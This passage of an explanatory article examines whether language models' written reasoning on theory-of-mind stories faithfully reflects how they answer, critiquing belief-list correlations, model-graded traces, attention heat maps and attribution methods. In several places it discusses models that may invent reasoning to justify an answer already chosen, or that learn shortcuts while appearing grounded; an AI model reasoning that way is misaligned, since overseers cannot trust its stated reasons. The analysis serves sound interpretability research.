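| Unknown (5 times), truffles, licorice, truffles | Fail | It has Esther believe in the licorice, which she hasn't seen |
| Unknown (4 times), truffles (4 times) | Fail | It switches to truffles one sentence early |

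The last of these lists is arguably better than the annotation. Esther knows her own tastes and what she told her parents, so she could work out that the box holds truffles as soon as she reads the card, while the reader can't until the sixth sentence. A model has the whole story when it writes its list, so it could reasonably place the inference where Esther would make it, but the program would mark that placement wrong.

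The lists also contain beliefs without reasons. A model can answer the gift-box story correctly without mentioning the parents or Esther's love of truffles, so we can't tell from a correct list which cue the model presents as decisive. At most, where the belief changes suggests which sentence prompted the change.

### Accuracy with and without the list

Writing the list first raised accuracy on the false-belief questions from 49.9% to 53.8%, averaged over the six models. The effect varied a great deal with the type of story:

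| Story | Direct answer (%) | List first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| The container is transparent | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| The character can't understand the label | 35.4 | 27.1 |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9 | 50.4 |
| The question is about another character | 71.5 | 77.1 |
| The object changes by itself, as when mangos ripen | 55.7 | 43.6 |
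| The story includes irrelevant details | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| The character infers the contents from past experience | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| A known liar describes the contents | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| The character infers the contents from someone's preferences | 37.6 | 25.5 |

More than half of the overall gain comes from the unaltered stories. Accuracy rises only from 47.2% to 48.3% when the ten altered classes are weighted equally, and only from 78.5% to 79.1% across all questions, including controls.

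The gift-box story belongs to the last class in the table, where accuracy fell by 12 points. Of the stories here, those in this class are the most similar to the story of Matthew and the banana, because a statement about what someone likes decides the answer. Nickel and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps reduces the influence of early details on the final answer. That could explain why models fail to account for a character's inability to read, but it fits the gift-box story less well, since Esther's preference comes in the sixth of eight sentences.

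The figures for single models are very rough because a class usually has 8 to 14 false-belief questions, and sometimes fewer because the researchers dropped malformed outputs. For example, Llama 3's 37.5% on labels that the character can't understand is three questions out of eight.

### Right together and wrong together

Nickel and colleagues measure faithfulness by the correlation between correct lists and correct answers. Since each is either right or wrong, every question falls into one of four cells. Suppose a model produces these results on 200 questions:

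| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List right | 82 | 18 |
| List wrong | 18 | 82 |

The phi coefficient takes the product of the two cells in which list and answer agree, subtracts the product of the two in which they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\phi = \frac{82 \times 82 - 18 \times 18}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 100 \times 100}} = 0.64$$

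Phi is 1 if the list and the answer are always both right or both wrong, and 0 if a correct list makes a correct answer no more likely.

A phi of 0.64 is higher than that of any model in the study, but it could come from a model whose lists have no connection with its answers. Suppose 100 of the questions are easy and 100 are hard. On the easy ones, the model gets 90% of the lists right and, independently, 90% of the answers. Both are then right on 81 questions, only the list on 9, only the answer on 9, and neither on 1. On the hard questions, both success rates are 10%, so neither is right on 81 and both are right on 1. Phi is exactly 0 within each group (for the easy questions, 81 × 1 − 9 × 9 = 0). Adding the groups together gives the table above, so the correlation comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between them.

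Difficulty does vary this much in the real data. When Yi wrote a list first, it answered every unaltered false-belief question correctly but only one of the eight questions about labels that the character can't understand. If, within each class, a model's lists were right as often as its answers but otherwise unrelated to them, the differences between classes would produce a phi of about 0.24 for Yi and 0.26 for Llama 3, compared with the reported 0.31 and 0.58. On this assumption, difficulty could explain most of Yi's correlation but less than half of Llama 3's, although questions also differ in difficulty within a class.

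The design creates some of the remaining correlation. A correct list must end with the protagonist's final belief, which is usually also the answer to the false-belief question. A model that has written a correct list can therefore usually get the answer wrong only by contradicting its own last line, so a high phi partly reflects the model's self-consistency. The model may have read the answer off the list, or it may have worked out Esther's belief separately for the list and the answer.

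The correlation can't support Nickel and colleagues' further inference that the models are generally not making up reasoning to justify an answer they had already chosen. A model that did this could first guess what Esther believes and then write a sequence of beliefs leading to that guess. If the list was correct whenever the guess was right and incorrect whenever the guess was wrong, phi would be 1.

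A low phi wouldn't prove that a model ignores its list, either. A model might list a wrong belief partway through, end on the right one and copy that into its answer. The list would count as wrong and the answer as right, which lowers phi even though the answer came from the list. Measuring how often the answer matches the last belief in the list, whether or not either is correct, would be more informative, but it still wouldn't show that changing the list would change the answer.

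The researchers call a model faithful if the correlation is at least 0.4 and statistically significant. They also tried rougher ways of scoring the lists. One finds the longest sequence of beliefs that the list shares with the annotation, in the same order, and divides its length by the list's length. The list that switched to truffles one sentence early would score 7/8. Another computes the share of belief changes in the list, such as from unknown to truffles, that also appear in the annotation. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with correct answers.

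| Model | Strict test (phi) | Longest shared sequence | Shared changes of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Yi 34B | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| DBRX | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

All of these correlations are significant, but Vicuna and Yi miss the 0.4 threshold on the strict test. The researchers still conclude that models are "mostly faithful". On the longest-shared-sequence measure, only Vicuna reaches the threshold (Llama 3's unrounded figure is 0.398). The researchers regard the strict test as the precise measure and the others as approximations, but whether a model counts as faithful depends heavily on how its lists are scored. Judging by the reported p-values, each coefficient is also based on only about 130 false-belief questions, not all 1,088.

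The researchers also checked for a placebo effect, in which asking for reasoning helps even when the reasoning is wrong. They divided the questions by whether the model's list was correct, and compared accuracy with and without the list in each group. Only Mixtral improved substantially where its lists were incorrect. The researchers conclude that reasoning generally has to be correct to help.

This check is flawed because it sorts questions by something the model produced during the run under test. Suppose the guessing model gets half of all questions right under either prompt, independently. Where its list is correct, its answer is correct too, so accuracy is 100% with the list and 50% without it. Where its list is incorrect, accuracy falls from 50% to 0%. Correct reasoning would seem to help enormously and incorrect reasoning would seem to hurt, even though writing the list didn't change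 the model's overall accuracy.

The study also left out models trained by reinforcement learning to write reasoning, because researchers usually can't make them follow a fixed format. It therefore provides no direct evidence about models like those Zhong and colleagues trained. These models write free-text traces, which need a different scoring method.

### Grades from other language models

Zhong and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, grade traces out of ten without being told which model had written them. The graders scored logical consistency, efficiency and accuracy to the story, which the paper calls "faithfulness".

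| Model that wrote the traces | Logical consistency | Accuracy to the story | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, on OpenToM | 4.2 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Thinking-RFT, on OpenToM | 8.3 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Untrained, on ToMATO | 5.4 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Thinking-RFT, on ToMATO | 8.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Untrained, on ExploreToM | 4.5 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Thinking-RFT, trained and graded on ExploreToM | 1.0 | 9.8 | 8.2 |

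On OpenToM and ToMATO, training made the traces more coherent and much more accurate, but slightly less efficient. The model trained on the shortcut-prone ExploreToM had the highest accuracy score in the table, but its traces were too short to contain invented details. Zhong and colleagues call this score meaningless and add that shortcut training degrades reasoning while "making the model appear grounded".

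That result rules out the score as a measure of causal faithfulness. A model can score close to ten by writing almost nothing, even though such a trace doesn't show what produced the answer. A causally faithful trace can also score badly. Suppose a model writes that Sophie watched Frank move the onion, which didn't happen, and answers "no" for that reason. The trace contains a false statement, but it shows why the model got the answer wrong.

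The logical consistency score does separate the shortcut-trained model from the others, which may make it a better candidate, but that model's score is oddly low. Zhong and colleagues define consistency as coherence and the absence of contradictions, and a very short trace has little room for contradictions. The graders may have penalised missing steps instead. The paper doesn't report how well the graders' scores agree with human judgements.

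Even a perfect grader has only the text to judge, so it can't determine whether a model answered from its trace or directly from the story. The higher grades on OpenToM and ToMATO are good evidence that Thinking-RFT produces better-written and more accurate reasoning, but they support only the weakest version of the grounding claim, which is that the traces mention the right facts.

### Sorting the mistakes

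Incorrect traces may be more revealing than correct ones, because the error in the reasoning may match the error in the answer. Zhong and colleagues had three PhD students independently sort the Thinking-RFT model's mistakes on OpenToM and ToMATO into predefined categories, and kept the labels that at least two of them agreed on. About half of the genuine mistakes came from losing track of the relevant person or object. In a typical case, the model treats a second-order question as a first-order one. In the ice-cream story, it would work out where Mary thinks the man is (the church) instead of where John thinks she will go.

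In these cases the reasoning and the answer were both wrong, as expected if the answer came from the reasoning. But this could also happen if the model misread the question at the start and carried the misreading into both. The roughly 15% of errors with sound reasoning and a wrong option are clearer evidence, because there the model did not follow its trace. The model got about one question in ten wrong on each dataset, so such errors occurred on only about 1.5% of all questions.

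This analysis covers only the wrong-answer column of the two-by-two table. The students didn't examine correct answers, so they couldn't find cases in which the model reasoned badly but still answered correctly. One would expect such cases from a model that uses a shortcut, like the small model in the study by Lu and colleagues that overlooked the pumpkin's move and still named the right container.

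Zhong and colleagues used their diagnosis to change the training. They required the model to state, at each level of nesting, whose mind the question is about and what that person's belief concerns, and gave it an extra point if it got all of these right. Accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.6% on OpenToM and from 90.0% to 91.9% on ToMATO. If confusion about people and objects caused half of the mistakes, eliminating it should have raised accuracy by about five points on each dataset. Either much of the confusion remained after the extra reward, or the confusion in the traces wasn't always what made the answers wrong. The paper doesn't report how often the model's statements were correct after this training, which would help decide between these explanations.

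Gong and colleagues read the traces behind wrong answers from existing reasoning models and found five recurring types of error:

- **Evidence grounding:** the model relies on something that isn't in the story, for example by choosing a red basket because it "sounds plausible".
- **State tracking:** it gets the order of events wrong or forgets who could see them, and so updates Owen's belief after he has left.
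- **Perspective attribution:** it gives a character its own knowledge, or answers about the wrong person.
- **Discourse misinterpretation:** it treats a character's claim about where an object is as a fact that everyone now knows.
- **Commonsense and causal errors:** it applies a stock script, such as a negotiation, to a conversation that doesn't fit it.

The first two categories are failures of the kind of grounding that Zhong and colleagues attribute to their trained model, so reasoning models don't always have it. But Gong and colleagues don't report how often each category occurs or whether different readers would sort the traces the same way. The categories also overlap. If a trace includes the claim that Owen believes the object is in its final place, the model may have failed to track his exit, or it may have tracked the exit and still attributed to him information he lacked. Full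 traces also aren't available for every model. OpenAI doesn't disclose them for o3 and o4-mini, so Gong and colleagues had to leave both out of their analysis of response lengths.

In this study, the traces were most useful as a source of hypotheses. Gong and colleagues noticed that the traces often contained attempts to justify the answer options, so they ran Hi-ToM without options. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's in reasoning mode rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B's without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. These results are much better evidence than the traces alone because they show that the options affected the answers. But checking up to fifteen options makes a response longer, so the cap on response length may account for some of the improvement.

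## Attention maps

Besides the text of the traces, Zhong and colleagues examined the trained model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much information each new token takes from each earlier one. Much of their case for grounding comes from pictures of these weights.

### From attention heads to heat maps

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the 7B version of Qwen2.5. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At token $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$ and compares it with a key $k_j$ for every token $j$ up to and including $i$. The better the match, the more the head passes on of that token's value $v_j$, another vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution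 Weights*, write the calculation as

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $y_i$ is the head's output. The numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights, and the weights for one token $i$ form a row. If the scores inside the exponentials are 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, the row is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A row always sums to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is useful.

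For their maps, Zhong and colleagues averaged the last layer's attention weights over all heads and combined the tokens of each input sentence into one column. Each row represents a token that the model generated, and lighter colours mean more attention. They rescaled each row so that readers could compare rows.

The paper doesn't specify whether each sentence's score is the sum or the average of its token weights, and the choice can change which sentence ranks first. For example, a 30-token sentence might have a weight of 0.01 on each token, and a 5-token sentence 0.03 on each. The long sentence ranks first by sum (0.30 to 0.15), but the short one ranks first by average.

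More importantly, the rescaling hides how much attention the sentences received in total. A row in which three sentences get 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 looks the same as one in which they get 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. In the first case, nearly all the weight went elsewhere, perhaps to the reasoning the model had written so far, which has no columns in the map. So these maps can't show whether an answer drew more on the story or on the trace.

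### The Matthew story and four others

In the story about Matthew and the banana, the Thinking-RFT model's map has bright vertical bands over the two decisive sentences, which describe Matthew's preference and the banana's removal. The bands appear while the model writes the crucial parts of its reasoning and again when it writes the answer. The untrained model, prompted to reason step by step, has a much more diffuse map and often attends to irrelevant details of what Grant does. The SFT and No-Thinking-RFT models miss the decisive sentences and concentrate on irrelevant material later in the input.

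Only the untrained model is directly comparable, because the SFT and No-Thinking-RFT models write only an answer, so their maps have too few rows to show a band. Distance may also explain part of the contrast. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports that in three small models, a token 50 places back gets 79–90% less attention than one five places back, and that attention is nearly flat beyond that. A model that answers immediately is still fairly close to the end of the story, so late sentences have an advantage that they would mostly lose by the end of a long trace.

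Even the difference from the untrained model has a simple alternative explanation. When a model writes that Matthew loves bananas, it most likely takes those words from the sentence that contains them, and so attends to that sentence. If one trace discusses Matthew's preference and the other discusses Grant's behaviour, their attention will probably differ in the same way. We may then learn little from the maps that we couldn't learn by reading the two traces.

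Zhong and colleagues show maps for four more stories, but only for the Thinking-RFT model. One is the onion story, where the bands lie over Sophie's exit and Frank's move. In another, which has the same structure, Gael and Ruben see some grapes in an envelope, Ruben leaves, and Gael hides the grapes somewhere else. The researchers name the first sight of the grapes and Gael's move as the anchor sentences and find bands over both. They don't list Ruben's exit, although the answer depends on it just as the answer to the onion story depends on Sophie's. If someone chooses the anchors for each story while looking at its map, several different patterns could pass for grounding.

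### Anchors in the top three

A larger check partly avoids this problem because other people chose the anchors. Zhong and colleagues took 50 stories from OpenToM and 50 from ToMATO and had three PhD students independently mark the smallest set of sentences that determines the right answer. Sentences marked by at least two students became the anchors. Zhong and colleagues then ranked each story's sentences by the average last-layer attention they received while the Thinking-RFT model wrote its reasoning and answer. A story counted as a success if the top three sentences included all the anchors or, for stories with more than three anchors, if all of the top three were anchors. By this measure, 89% of the stories were successes.

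To judge this number, one needs to know how often a random ranking would succeed. If a story has $n$ sentences and $k$ anchors, with $k$ at most 3, the probability that all the anchors land in the top three is

$$\frac{\binom{3}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Two anchors in a 12-sentence story would both rank in the top three by chance 4.5% of the time, because only 3 of the 66 possible pairs of sentences fall within the top three.

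| Sentences in the story | One anchor | Two anchors | Three anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 12 | 25% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 15% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Zhong and colleagues don't report how long the stories were or how many had one, two or three anchors, so the exact chance rate is unknown. But 89% is far above chance on any reasonable assumption. With 100 stories, sampling error puts the true rate between about 81% and 94%.

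Random ranking is a very weak baseline, though. Suppose five of the 12 sentences name the character in the question, and both anchors are among them. Picking three of those five at random captures both anchors 30% of the time, compared with 4.5% for random ranking, and requires no understanding of the story. Picking the last three sentences might also do well if the decisive move tends to come near the end. The paper also reports no capture rate for any other model. The table shows what one could conclude if each of these alternatives also scored close to 89%.

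| Missing comparison | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|
| The untrained model, writing a trace | The pattern was there before the training, so it can't explain the gain in accuracy |
| The SFT model | Training on answers is enough to produce it |
| The No-Thinking-RFT model | Reward is enough to produce it, without written reasoning |
| The model trained on ExploreToM | A model that has learned shortcuts can have it as well |
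| The last three sentences | The position of the anchors accounts for it |
| Sentences that name the character in the question | Matching a name accounts for it |

The SFT and No-Thinking-RFT models have no trace, so the comparison for them would have to use only attention while writing the answer. Low scores on OpenToM and ToMATO for all three versions that were trained differently or not at all would be good evidence that Thinking-RFT changes what the model attends to. They would not show whether that change is what improves the answers.

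The existing data could also show whether attention to the anchors is related to answering correctly. The model failed to cover the anchors in 11 stories, and it gets about one question in ten wrong on these datasets, but Zhong and colleagues don't report how much these cases overlap. If the 11 stories were mostly ones it got wrong, attention to the anchors would at least correlate with correct answers. If the model covered the anchors equally often when its answer was wrong, the measure would have little to do with how it answers.

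### The debate over attention as explanation

The question of whether attention weights explain a model's output predates today's language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small networks for tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Such a network reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer weights these vectors, and the classifier makes its prediction from their weighted sum. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and took the brightest words to be the reason for the prediction.

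If attention weights showed how important each word is to a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. One measure deletes each word in turn and records how much the prediction changes. On film reviews, the correlation between its ranking of the words and the ranking by attention was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with attention was 0.37 for a measure based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation between the gradient measure and attention was about 0.65.

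Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In a negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the trained network puts much of its weight on "waste". They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gives the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights typically moved the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. One exception was the task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and changing the weights often changed a positive prediction.

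Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace's altered weights don't belong to any working model. A trained model computes its attention weights with components trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace cut that link and searched for new weights separately for each text. Finding other weights also doesn't make the original ones wrong, because a prediction can have more than one explanation.

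They therefore trained complete second networks to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the attention weights couldn't move as far as in the earlier experiment without affecting the predictions. They then used the weights from both kinds of network to guide a simple classifier that sees each word on its own. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 (out of 1) with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to differ. So the ordinary weights carry information about which words matter for the task.

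Wiegreffe and Pinter still agree that their results should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful account of a prediction. They see less of a problem if the aim is a plausible account. The 89% figure is evidence of plausibility because it measures agreement with sentences that people chose. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same argument about explanations in general.

The numbers from 2019 don't transfer to a model like Qwen2.5, but some of the reasoning does, and it applies more strongly. In the older classifiers, all the information the output used from the text had to pass through a single attention layer. Qwen2.5 has 28 attention layers, and each can move information from the story to the current token. What the earlier layers have moved there reaches the output even if the last layer's heads add nothing.

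Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply includes a test that would also be easy to adapt. They forced attention to be equal for all words and found that classifiers did about as well as before on two news datasets. They dropped those datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One could make the last layer of the Thinking-RFT model spread its attention evenly over the story's sentences. If its traces and answers stayed the same, neither would depend on the bands in the maps.

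### Moving attention and watching behaviour

The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how results like these led researchers to move from observing attention to intervening on it. It cites experiments by Serrano and Smith in which removing high-attention words often made little difference to the prediction, while removing low-attention words sometimes ruined it.

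Dangal and Shakya intervened in this way on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two small LLaMA models to test whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model retain earlier context. They added a constant to the attention scores of all such tokens, in every layer and head, before the model turned the scores into weights. This raised the attention these tokens received by 16–24%. If attention to these tokens were what helped, the models should have predicted later words better.

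GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no reliable change. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The larger LLaMA got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Adding new commas at clause boundaries damaged predictions less than adding random words did. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of the information that builds up in their vectors, and that the attention they receive is largely a by-product.

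The study has clear weaknesses. The researchers verified the rise in attention only for tokens five places back, while some of the missing improvements are at 40 to 90 places. One of their supporting arguments also seems backwards. They say OPT-1.3B contradicts the idea that attention limits retrieval, because it retrieves facts from a text better than the smaller LLaMA, whose attention falls off more steeply. But if attention did limit retrieval, we would expect LLaMA to do worse. Pushing all heads towards commas and prepositions is also very different from pulling them away from the sentence that says what Matthew loves.

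*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (Santana and Vico, 2026) reports a small experiment that uses almost the same measure as the maps, last-layer attention averaged over heads. Santana and Vico gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 tasks with a tool that always failed. After repeated failures, they inserted a message telling the model that the problem wasn't its fault and that it could stop. The model gave up in 36% of the tasks with this message, compared with 8% with no message and 8% when the message's words were scrambled. Yet the scrambled message received more of the total attention than the readable one, 0.55 against 0.43. Both messages contained the same words, so vocabulary can't explain the difference. Odd text seems to attract attention whether or not the model acts on it.

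### What a last-layer weight leaves out

By the last layer, the vector at a token's position also contains information that earlier layers mixed in from the text before it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) made this point in *Staying True to Your Word* about the older classifiers, where a weight refers to a word in its context. They tried to make attention more informative by training each vector to stay closer to its own word. In the onion story, the full stop after Frank's move could hold the information that Sophie had already left. A high weight on that sentence might then carry that information, and a low weight on the mention of her exit wouldn't show that the model hadn't used it.

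Averaging attention over heads can hide the head that determines the next word. Suppose a layer has four heads. One puts 0.8 of its weight on the sentence about Matthew's preference and 0.1 on a description of the kitchen, while the other three put nothing on his preference and 0.3 each on the kitchen. The kitchen gets more weight on average, 0.25 to 0.20, even if the first head alone determines the next word. Heads in real models also differ a great deal. *Surgery* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, compares two heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and finds that one in the last layer sends much of its attention to a single token, while one in the first layer doesn't.

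An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention although it carries little information. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token of the text often gets the highest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and similar models. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the rule that tokens attend only backwards. Every later token can attend to the first one, which receives nothing from them, so it is a convenient place for unneeded weight. Dangal and Shakya found the effect by accident. At a distance of exactly 100 tokens, one model's average attention jumped to 3.7 times its level at five tokens, because their sampling had landed on the start of the text.

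Sinks probably don't explain the 89%. In the prompts that Zhong and colleagues used, instructions come before the story, so the first token should lie outside the ranked sentences. A sink within the story would usually push an anchor out of the top three and lower the score. But sinks show that a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect.

The reason lies in the formula for a head's output, which multiplies each weight by a value vector. A large weight on a tiny vector passes on almost nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure what token $j$ contributes to an output $o_i$ as

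$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the head has converted it to the form that it adds to the layer's output. The second factor is its length relative to the output, and the cosine is positive if it points in the same direction as the output and negative if it points the other way. Take the simplest case, in which all vectors lie on one line. A sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value of −0.1, and the word "loves" has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. The output is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.32. The sink contributes −0.08 of this, or −25%, and "loves" contributes 0.40, or 125%. An attention map would show the sink as four times as important.

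Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens in four ways, deleted the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens other than sinks, and recorded how much worse the models became at predicting text. Contributions were the best of the four rankings at identifying the tokens that mattered, and raw attention weights were the worst. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) likewise finds that the tokens with the highest weights are an imperfect guide to what a head passes on, even with the sink excluded. Zhong and colleagues could rank their sentences by contribution instead of weight, which would address the problem of size and direction, though still only for a single layer.

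The 89% result is good evidence that the Thinking-RFT model's last layer attends to the sentences that people consider decisive, but it doesn't show whether that attention determined what the model wrote. Testing this would require intervening on the attention itself, as researchers have tried between the sentences of a trace. One could block all attention to the sentence about Matthew's love of bananas, first only in the last layer and then in every layer from the start of the trace. If the model still wrote that Matthew loves bananas after the last-layer block but not after the full one, it would have relied on the sentence, but not through the weights in the map.

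## Token and sentence attribution

Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to a particular output. Researchers sometimes use attention weights for this, but a more direct method is to hide a sentence and measure how much less probable the model's response becomes.

### Masking sentences of the onion story

Suppose a model reads the onion story, writes "Sophie did not see the move" and answers "yes". We keep this response fixed and compute its log-probability:

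$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the response tokens before it. Computing $F$ takes a single pass because the model only assigns probabilities to an existing text. We then mask a sentence of the story, for example by replacing its tokens with the token that normally marks the end of a text, and compute $F$ again. The sentence's score is the drop in $F$. With natural logarithms, a drop of 0.69 means the response became half as probable, and a drop of 2.30 means it became a tenth as probable.

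The sum can cover all or part of the response. The table below gives separate scores for the reasoning step and the answer, using invented numbers.

| What we mask | Probability of the step | Drop | Probability of "yes" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | | 0.98 | |
| Sophie and Frank find the onion in a box | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Sophie leaves | 0.03 | 2.30 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
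| Frank moves the onion | 0.06 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| The step "Sophie did not see the move" | | | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Sophie's leaving matters most for the step but hardly at all for the answer. When the model answers, its trace still contains the sentence saying that she didn't see the move, so it can take the fact from there. Because the trace stays fixed, masking the story tests only the prompt's direct effect on the answer. We would expect a cue to have a large score for the step and a small one for the answer if its influence passed through the trace.

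Masking requires a new pass for every sentence, while gradient methods score all tokens at once. But gradients measure sensitivity only to tiny changes, which may not predict the effect of removing a word. If the model is already certain, changing "leaves" slightly may have no effect even though deleting it would have a large one. Integrated gradients therefore averages the sensitivity at several points between a blank input and the real one. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses 20 points. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measures the sensitivity of the model's whole predicted distribution, or of its uncertainty, and outperforms established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

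### Two tests of a score

A deletion test masks the input piece by piece, starting with the highest-scoring pieces, and recomputes the probability of the same response each time. If the scores are good, the probability should fall early, so a smaller area under the probability curve indicates a better ranking. For example, if the probability is scaled to run from 1 for the full story to 0 for a fully masked one, a good ranking of three sentences might give 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, with an area of 0.30. The reverse ranking might give 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, with an area of 0.67. Most of the studies below report this area as RISE.

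In the other test, a researcher inserts a few sentences into a long filler text and asks a question that can be answered only from those sentences. The recall, or recovery rate, is the share of the inserted tokens that rank in the top 10% by attribution score.

Planted evidence works because the model can't easily guess an arbitrary number, so a correct answer must come from the sentence that contains the number. In the onion story, a model can say "yes" for many reasons, so its answer doesn't have to come from a particular sentence.

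### Following credit back through the trace

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval questions that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly with and without a written reasoning trace. They computed attribution scores for the tokens before the answer. As the traces got longer, their share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%. Writing a trace lowered recovery of the planted evidence from 26% to below 10%, even though the ranking excluded the trace's own tokens.

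The scores aren't wrong, since the trace really is the answer's immediate source. They just stop there. Walker and Ewetz go further back by scoring every generated sentence against all the text before it, including earlier generated sentences. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that each sentence's scores add up to 1. To find a story sentence's total share, they multiply the shares along each path to the answer and add up the paths. If $A$ is the table of direct shares, the totals are

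$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A^2$ covers paths with one stop in between, $A^3$ those with two, and so on.

In the invented example, the step gets 88.7% of the credit for the answer, and Sophie's leaving gets 3.7% directly. Her leaving also gets 55.7% of the credit for the step, so its total share of the credit for the answer is 3.7% + 88.7% × 55.7%, or about 53%. Frank's move has a total share of 35%, and the discovery of the onion has 12%.

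Like the rescaled attention maps, these shares don't show how large the effects were. They would be the same if every drop in the answer column were a hundredth of its size, so one should also report the raw drops.

Walker and Ewetz tested their method on maths word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. They counted a needed sentence as covered if its share of the credit was within 50% of an equal split. Tracing credit through the trace improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. With masking scores and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage rose from 24% to 42%, so most needed sentences still got too much or too little credit. The distractors were also far easier to dismiss than story details such as a paragraph about what Grant does with a banana.

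### FlashTrace

Scoring every token of a long trace separately is slow. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, scores a whole span at once. It works inside the model, where a token's vector $y$ at each layer is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens and other components. The score of a contribution $z$ is

$$\max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $y$ is (3, 1) and $z$ is (2, 0), removing $z$ shrinks the total from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. A contribution of (−1, 0) pulls the other way and scores 0, which means that evidence against the response disappears from the results.

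FlashTrace adds up the vectors of all the tokens in a span and then scores contributions to the sum. This saves time because a source token has the same value vector for every later token, so only the attention weights have to be added up.

The method then runs in two rounds. The first explains the answer and divides the credit between the prompt and the trace. The second explains the trace, with each of its tokens weighted by its score from the first round. The final scores for the prompt are

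$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}$$

where $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are the prompt's scores from the two rounds and $\rho_0$ is the share of the credit that went to the trace in the first. This is the same sum as 3.7% + 88.7% × 55.7%, with different basic scores. More rounds are possible, but Pan and colleagues used only one extra round in their main tests.

FlashTrace showed the clearest benefit on variable tracking, where the model follows a chain of assignments through a text. Of the tasks tested, this is the closest to following an object from place to place. FlashTrace recovered 51–76% of the relevant tokens, and no competing method recovered more than about 25%. On the mathematics dataset MATH, its deletion score was 0.348, barely better than the 0.354 of Information Flow Routes (IFR), an earlier method that adds up contributions in a similar way. FlashTrace explained 5,000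 generated tokens in under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest alternative.

Pan and colleagues say the score measures how much of a token's information reaches the span, not the token's direct causal effect. They rely on the deletion tests to connect the two.

### How far back to trace

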